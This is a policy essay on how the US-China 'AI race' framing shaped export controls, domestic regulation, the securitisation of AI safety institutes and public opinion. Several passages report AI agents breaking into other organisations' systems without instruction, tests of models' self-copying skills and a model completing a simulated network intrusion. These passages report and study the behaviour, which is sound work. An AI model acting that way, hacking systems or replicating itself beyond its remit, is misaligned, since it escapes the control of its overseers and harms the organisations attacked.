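American officials began to treat China as a rival in AI long before anyone knew whether it was trying to build superintelligence. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on what the technology meant for defence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

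In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as quoted in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer. The commission asked for more research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

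### Keeping advanced chips from China

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went further in September 2022, saying that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and that it would usually refuse to grant one. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The department said it acted because China used advanced computing to develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own people.

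Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded by designing slower versions that stayed within the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on such chips. The Commerce Department tightened the limits in 2023. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy.

The controls were strict, but like the nuclear suppliers' guidelines of the 1970s, they mainly restricted other countries. American developers could still build what they liked.

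### The same argument against rules at home

By 2024 companies were citing China as a reason not to regulate American developers. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, so the warning about China may not have been the deciding factor.

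The argument had more influence in Washington. President Trump replaced Biden's executive order with one intended to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt "European-style regulations". The House of Representatives voted the same month to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Abiri records that supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race.

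The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Many senators thought states should be able to protect children and artists from misuse of AI while Congress had no law of its own. In securitization theory, the Senate was the audience, and it rejected the measure even though many of its members accepted that China was a threat.

Trump's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, released later that month, opened by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan called for removing federal rules that slowed AI, speeding up permits for data centres, using more AI in the Pentagon and steering some federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also proposed better enforcement of the chip controls, including ways to check where exported chips were, and government tests of advanced models for national security risks. The plan therefore used the race to justify limits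 on China and fewer limits on American companies, while keeping some testing at home.

In December 2025 Trump tried again to restrict state laws, this time by executive order. His administration set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026). By the following June, the department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California and New York nevertheless passed laws on the most advanced models.

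### Two ideas of winning

Officials who agreed that the United States was in a race with China disagreed about how to win it. Many of Biden's advisers thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, might gain a permanent advantage. If so, every advanced chip that reached China was a danger. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first "AI czar", said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, a Chinese company that could not buy from Nvidia would buy from a Chinese chipmaker instead and help it grow.

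Nvidia made the same case, which also suited its business. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, its chief executive, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip that was no longer Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the rule that followed in January. Officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

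Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that the government approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese companies, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). The companies had requested far more. Alibaba, for example, got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford, 2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, even though the Pentagon had already listed it as a company linked to China's military.

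Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres, mainly because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese-made chips. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. China began admitting limited numbers in August under its own import licences. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

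Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could sometimes rent computing power from data centres abroad, but the Commerce Department had just restricted this too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, roughly what 760 H200s provide. It also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and cancels Biden's Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

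The Commerce Department's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign of a split within the government. In less than a year, the same administration had both relaxed and tightened controls on China's access to chips, citing security each time. Framing AI as a race set the goal of staying ahead of China but did not settle whether selling chips would help achieve it.

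### Who promoted the race

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on the Action Plan, and the leading AI companies sent submissions. Transformer found more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which cited China in support of every policy it proposed. The table draws on the passages that Abiri and Transformer quote or describe.

| Company | What it said about competition | Some of what it requested |
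|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state AI laws, fewer copyright limits on training data, more data centres |
| Google | Policy would decide a "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state rules on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | China was building powerful systems with military as well as civilian uses | More energy for data centres, fewer barriers to using AI, government capacity to test powerful models |

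Each company used the rivalry to support policies it already wanted, but not all of them wanted less government. Anthropic asked for testing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter chip controls, which Nvidia opposed. Those controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its position is partly self-interested too.

Technology companies had for years used competition with China to argue against other kinds of regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced this argument through disputes over monopolies, privacy and public spending. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that competition bills in Congress would harm national security.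 Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the technology industry.

The AI Now Institute points out that Biden, in his 2021 order on competition, rejected the argument for tolerating monopolies at home to counter foreign ones, and called for more competition instead. China was also taking action against Alibaba and Tencent at the time, which made it harder to claim that Beijing left its technology companies alone.

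Transformer offers some evidence about the motives behind warnings about China. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which warned that America was falling behind, also won large Pentagon contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the incentive for everyone in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

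This evidence shows who benefited, but not that their lobbying caused the policies. Lobbying does not explain the chip controls well, because they took away much of Nvidia's Chinese business and came a month before ChatGPT's release. Several officials behind the controls had worked at research institutes concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the institutes that shaped Biden's approach, as the article discloses.

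Even without lobbying, American officials had reason to worry about China as a competitor. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and told Chinese officials to master advanced chips and software. A year later the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

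It is less clear that China is racing towards AGI. Its main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would probably require. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that this reflects a lack of interest. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese developers were short of computing power and that some thought they might never catch up. Lack of interest and lack of computing power may each be part of the explanation, since a country with few advanced chips has good reason to concentrate on practical uses. Competition over exports, factories and military equipment would justify some controls on chips, but it is weaker support for the claim that America could lose its lead by spending a few weeks on safety testing.

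### Washington after Mythos

Until 2026, the Trump administration used competition with China mainly to argue against federal oversight. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks. Officials then drafted an order asking companies to show their most capable models to the government before release.

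*Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the draft order proposed a review of up to 90 days, while companies pressed for 14. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. Sacks, who was no longer the AI czar, called him to warn that the order would hurt America in the race with China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also opposed the draft. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

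He signed a similar order on 2 June, with a review of up to 30 days. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough in cyber operations to be covered. Developers of those models may then give the government early access and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model before the public does. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details of the voluntary scheme, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

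The order forbids turning the scheme into a mandatory licence, and the White House said that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. The Commerce Department already had voluntary testing agreements with some developers, a practice Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration, and Trump's Action Plan had proposed government tests. But according to Taft, this was Trump's first order to give the government a role in assessing how advanced models could affect security.

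National framing therefore does not always favour acceleration. In June, officials still presented the nation as what needed protection, but the threat now included an American company's model and anyone who might use a similar one against banks or hospitals. They could support testing for this reason without accepting that AI endangered humanity. Part of the order also encouraged faster use of AI by giving government agencies and infrastructure operators better access to AI tools for defence.

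Framing AI as a race with China probably weakened the order, though it did not stop it. Trump's explanation in May is unusually direct evidence that competition with China changed a decision about oversight. But the race may not have been the only reason the review was cut from 90 days to 30. Companies also lose money when a release is late, and 30 days was a compromise between their figure and the government's.

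In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disputes the reasoning behind the cancellation. He points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for about four years, and that its companies largely caught up with American ones in that time. China's rules are much more demanding than Trump's order. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots and test them on thousands of sensitive questions, and a chatbot must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval.

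Sheehan gives more weight to researchers, money and computing power than to regulation, which he does not claim helped China. He says American companies have regained some of their advantage because they have more money and computing power. The comparison is also limited because China's rules were mainly about censorship. Abiri adds that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 draft, apparently to help its own developers. China's experience makes it hard to believe that a voluntary month-long review would cause the United States to lose the AI race, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a long pause.

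### "Not going to be putting on brakes"

The administration faced stronger demands for restraint in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Amodei called for slower development of new models, and Altman and Musk supported him. Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and he had also called warnings about AI a "hoax".

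Three days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to use independent auditors to check whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It commits the companies to more checks without requiring them to slow down, so Trump could sign it while still opposing a slowdown. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

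On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will examine how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and make recommendations on the government's role in overseeing the technology.

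Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with AI's dangers. Like Aschenbrenner, he treats the lead as a source of safety, but he did not say how large it must be before the country can give up some of it to take precautions. His group had 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) reported on 23 November that he would also run the White House cybersecurity office until the Senate confirms a permanent head.

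## What changes when security agencies take charge of AI risk

By appointing Clayton, Trump gave the director of national intelligence a leading part in deciding how the government should oversee AI. The group will also work on cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. In Balzacq's "sociological" view of security, an appointment like this can matter more than a speech, because officials apply their existing tools, partners and secrecy to the new subject. Official documents from Britain, the United States and the European Union show how far this has happened.

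### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four priorities for testing: misuse, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. These priorities included security from the start. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

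The American AI Safety Institute, also founded in November 2023, had a remit covering national security, public safety and individual rights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in a statement published on 3 June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*), but he gave the new centre mainly national security work.

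| Danger | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | A priority | The main focus | The main focus |
| Bias and discrimination | A priority | Left to other officials | Not named |
| Loss of control | A priority | Kept | Not named |
| Foreign AI systems | Not singled out | Tests of models from any country | Particular attention to adversaries' systems |

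Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the institute had always had, and that its work did not centre on bias (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This conflicts with the founding paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for early tests. But the first test results the institute published, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous action and safeguards, so Kyle's description fits its practice better than its remit. The institute also kept studying how AI persuades people, which the founding paper had listed partly as a harm to society.

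Loss of control remained a concern in Britain after the change. In the same statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks.

Lutnick told the American centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In September 2025, one of the centre's first large published evaluations found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gives an advocacy group's more favourable view, that the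 centre continued the old institute's core mission.

The word "demonstrable" matters most for loss of control. A tester can show that a model helps someone write malicious code, but in 2025 nobody could have shown a model permanently escaping human control. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems without being told to, which makes part of the danger demonstrable. Officials who wait for a demonstration of permanent loss of control would learn of it too late to prevent it.

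### Who gains authority and what becomes secret

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*). No British security agency took it over. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads a separate programme to protect the government from cyberattacks, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

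Security officials have gained more authority in the United States, where the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models fall under Trump's voluntary review scheme. The Commerce Department's centre, which the administration has since renamed again to include the words "Super Intelligence", has lost independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence.

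The centre has also stopped publishing its safety research, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and Congress began asking why in August. The reason may be security, but the centre had also lost two directors since April, one within days of his appointment, and its budget is only $10 million a year. No official has given a public reason.

Some secrecy also predated the security label. In Britain, techUK (2024) reported a year before the renaming that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential and withhold sensitive results. There are good reasons for this. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass, and a full account of a successful attack could help criminals. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the institute's judgement. Few people can dispute the results of a classified test, whereas anyone can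 read the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act and argue that it is too high or too low.

### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. Member governments added defence and national security during the negotiations, arguing that the EU's treaties leave national security to each country.

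The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a short list of exceptions. An intelligence service that used the same software only to protect national security would be exempt from the ban and from the Act's duties on record-keeping and human oversight. Human rights law and any national rules on surveillance would still apply.

The word "exclusively" limits the gap. If police borrow the intelligence service's software for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. It also covers a product that a company sells to both military and civilian buyers. A model on general sale is therefore subject to the systemic-risk duties even if an army buys it, but the Act does not govern the army's exclusively military use of it.

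The scope of the national security exclusion depends largely on who decides that a purpose concerns national security. A government usually makes that claim itself and may keep its reasons secret. But judges may narrow the exclusion, since the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2020 case on telephone and internet records that a government cannot escape European law merely by invoking national security.

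European governments wrote this exception permanently into an ordinary law and did not have to declare an emergency to do so. An agency can rely on it without persuading any new audience that survival is at stake.

### Whether governments now accept more risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race has lowered the safety standard that military AI must meet. They blame AI companies and "AI safety" organisations more than the military or intelligence agencies. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and Khlaaf specialises in the safety of critical systems.

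Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. In Starr's approach, engineers estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and a democratic society then decides how much of that risk it will tolerate. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West reject the idea that a race with China leaves no time to set such limits, because the United States developed them during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

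Safety engineers turn a limit into a maximum failure rate for each protective function. On one widely used scale, a function in the weakest of four bands fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, while one in the strongest band fails no more than once in 10,000 times. If a military AI system's filter for false map coordinates missed one in twenty, it would fall in the weakest band, and an engineer would have to show that this was good enough for choosing targets.

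Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have kept this discipline's vocabulary but changed its meaning. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for one particular use. Developers now use the term to support broad claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or a setting. They also test a model's general abilities, whereas aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West count the British institute among the bodies that adopted this approach.

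They make a good case that the methods differ, but a weaker one that accepted risk thresholds fell. They don't compare any limit before and after a change, and they concede that nobody has yet agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI. They can support the narrower claim that military AI is entering service without meeting standards that other dangerous equipment has to meet.

Their examples support that claim unevenly. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, for testing general capabilities and for being replaced by a unit for "rapid" experiments. But they also say that little is known about how that unit will test systems, so the example shows poor disclosure more than poor safety. Israel's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza is more troubling. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that officers knew one system, Lavender, wrongly marked people about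 one time in ten, which the Israeli military disputes. Even if the report is right, nothing connects the decision to accept those errors to the language of AI safety institutes, and an army at war may accept errors for its own reasons.

The Pentagon provides better evidence. In May 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut about half the staff of the office that independently tests new weapons. In January 2026 he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He came close to saying officially that the race justifies more risk, though he gave no figure for how much.

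Khlaaf and West also dismiss loss of control as speculative, which was easier to do before the break-ins of 2026. Defence officials are sometimes the cautious ones in their account, which quotes the US Navy's chief information officer warning that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advising against using them in operations. Khlaaf and West object to letting developers define safety and want AI held to established military standards instead, so a strict security agency could be an ally.

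### What security bodies can do that others cannot

The founders of the British institute argued in 2023 that only governments can test for some dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, where much of what a tester would need to know is secret by law, so an ordinary company can't tell whether a model's answers are correct. In 2025 the agency that maintains American warheads helped Anthropic build a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

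Security law can also compel companies to cooperate. The reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order rested on the Defense Production Act, a law passed during the Korean War. The British institute has no comparable power and depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

Funding is also easier to obtain. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's budget was already about eight times that of its American counterpart. But a security remit does not guarantee funding, since the American centre has one too and remains tiny.

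The British institute has used its money and access to measure how fast the threat from hackers is growing. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended organisation.

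The AI Security Institute also evaluated open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So when a company limits a dangerous model to trusted partners, defenders may have only about half a year to fix their systems before a similar model is available to everyone, and no government can recall a model that people have already copied.

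The institute kept working on loss of control. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it announced a £15 million fund for research on how to keep AI systems acting as their designers intend. That December it reported that the best models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though it thought the models were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the danger, warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

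### Which dangers the security route neglects

Security bodies handle cyberattacks and weapons well because these dangers resemble their existing work. Both involve attackers, an agency already watches for such people, and testers can measure how much a model helps them. Bias has no attacker, and both governments dropped it from their institutes' announced priorities. British ministers said other programmes would deal with it, which is reasonable if those programmes have comparable access to the most advanced models.

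Spending follows a similar pattern. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised £165 million for protection against biological threats and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. These sums are only a rough guide to what ministers fear, because laboratories cost more than economic research.

A security agency is also badly placed to examine harm done by its own side. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised this problem when the British institute partnered with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, as AI companies were starting to sell their models to armed forces. An institute that helps the military adopt AI has less reason to publicise the technology's failures. In Europe, the AI Act excludes purely military systems, so its regulators don't oversee them either.

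Loss of control falls between these groups. Testing for it requires some of the same skills as cybersecurity, since a model that escaped its developer would have to break into computers and hide. This helps explain why British testers kept testing for it. But security agencies usually respond to a threat by keeping outsiders away from the technology and strengthening the defences of likely targets. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, for instance, will first work on disease detection and vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million, largely in computing and access to their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. Such work helps protect the country against misuse but doesn't limit what either company builds.

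If the danger is the model itself, someone must be able to make the developer stop. The British institute's founding paper says that the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release models. The institute could warn the prime minister that control of a model might fail, but not order any company to wait.

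## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

Britain's institute could not stop a company without a new law, and Parliament would have to accept that the danger justified one. Legislators pay some attention to what voters think. A government may also have to persuade the public, among other audiences, before it treats AI as a security issue, and the public is the easiest of these to survey. Since at least 2018, researchers have been asking Americans about racing China, cooperating with it and regulating AI.

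### An early test of race messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether short messages could change Americans' views of a race with China. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to Open Philanthropy, funded the study.

Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of the sample read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three messages, chosen at random:

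- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by an American security official that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush out military systems they did not fully understand, which could cause a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's view that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
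- The common-humanity message repeated this warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but thought that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

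| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risk | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a web chapter on the experiment by the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that the message lowered agreement by 27 per cent. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, so the 27 per cent figure makes the change sound bigger than it was.

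The figure matches the relative fall in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and gave people who answered "don't know" the average for the whole sample. The average was about 0.61 among people who read no extra message and 0.45 among those who read about the risk of war, a fall of 27 per cent when calculated from the unrounded averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would have averaged about 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 per cent. In their own summary, Zhang and Dafoe write that the information "slightly decreases" support.

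Even this small effect may be due to chance. The experiment made six comparisons, testing each of three messages against no message on two statements. If no message had any effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). These six were not fully independent, so the figure is only a rough estimate. The effect is also doubtful because the common-humanity message described the same dangers but left support for military investment unchanged. The closing quotations might explain the difference, since Musk blamed competition between countries and Hawking ended hopefully.

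People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many Americans do not think the two policies exclude each other. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because careless answers would also produce a result near zero, but later polls suggest the same conclusion.

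All participants read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the race frame itself. A 2016 study of autonomous weapons by the political scientist Michael Horowitz came closer to measuring it, and found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons if other countries were doing so. America's New Majority Project, a polling project founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked voters the same question before and after raising the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still preferred limits. The poll had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answer because they noticed what the pollster was suggesting. Still, both results suggest that the race frame makes some people more willing to speed up development.

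Warnings about the risk to humanity may have had little effect in 2018 because few people were very afraid of AI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about 15 global risks, respondents rated AI among the least likely to cause harm within ten years and among the least severe. Opinion has since become more negative. According to Napolitan News Service (2026), 48 per cent of registered voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America in July 2025 and 28 per cent thought they were bad. By March 2026, each group was 39 per cent. The same warnings might therefore have a different effect today.

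### Wanting both the lead and the rules

Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025, RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest" (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. RAND paid for the work from its own income and donations.

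People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in AI, and that their fear of Chinese leadership reflects their view of China in general. It also concludes that the public agrees with the White House that winning the race should be a top national priority. The answers do not fully support that conclusion, because the two questions did not cover what people would give up to lead.

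*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Forty-three per cent called this extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans gave one of the two strongest answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Pew and RAND used different scales, so Pew's 43 per cent does not mean that support had fallen since RAND's survey. Adding the "somewhat important" answers brings Pew's total to 77 per cent, close to RAND's 72.

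In Pew's survey, only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead and a third were unsure. A politician who claims that the United States must catch up will find a receptive public, as Kennedy did with the missile gap, whether or not the claim is true.

The public supports regulation at least as strongly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters that May, 80 per cent thought regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19 per cent chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

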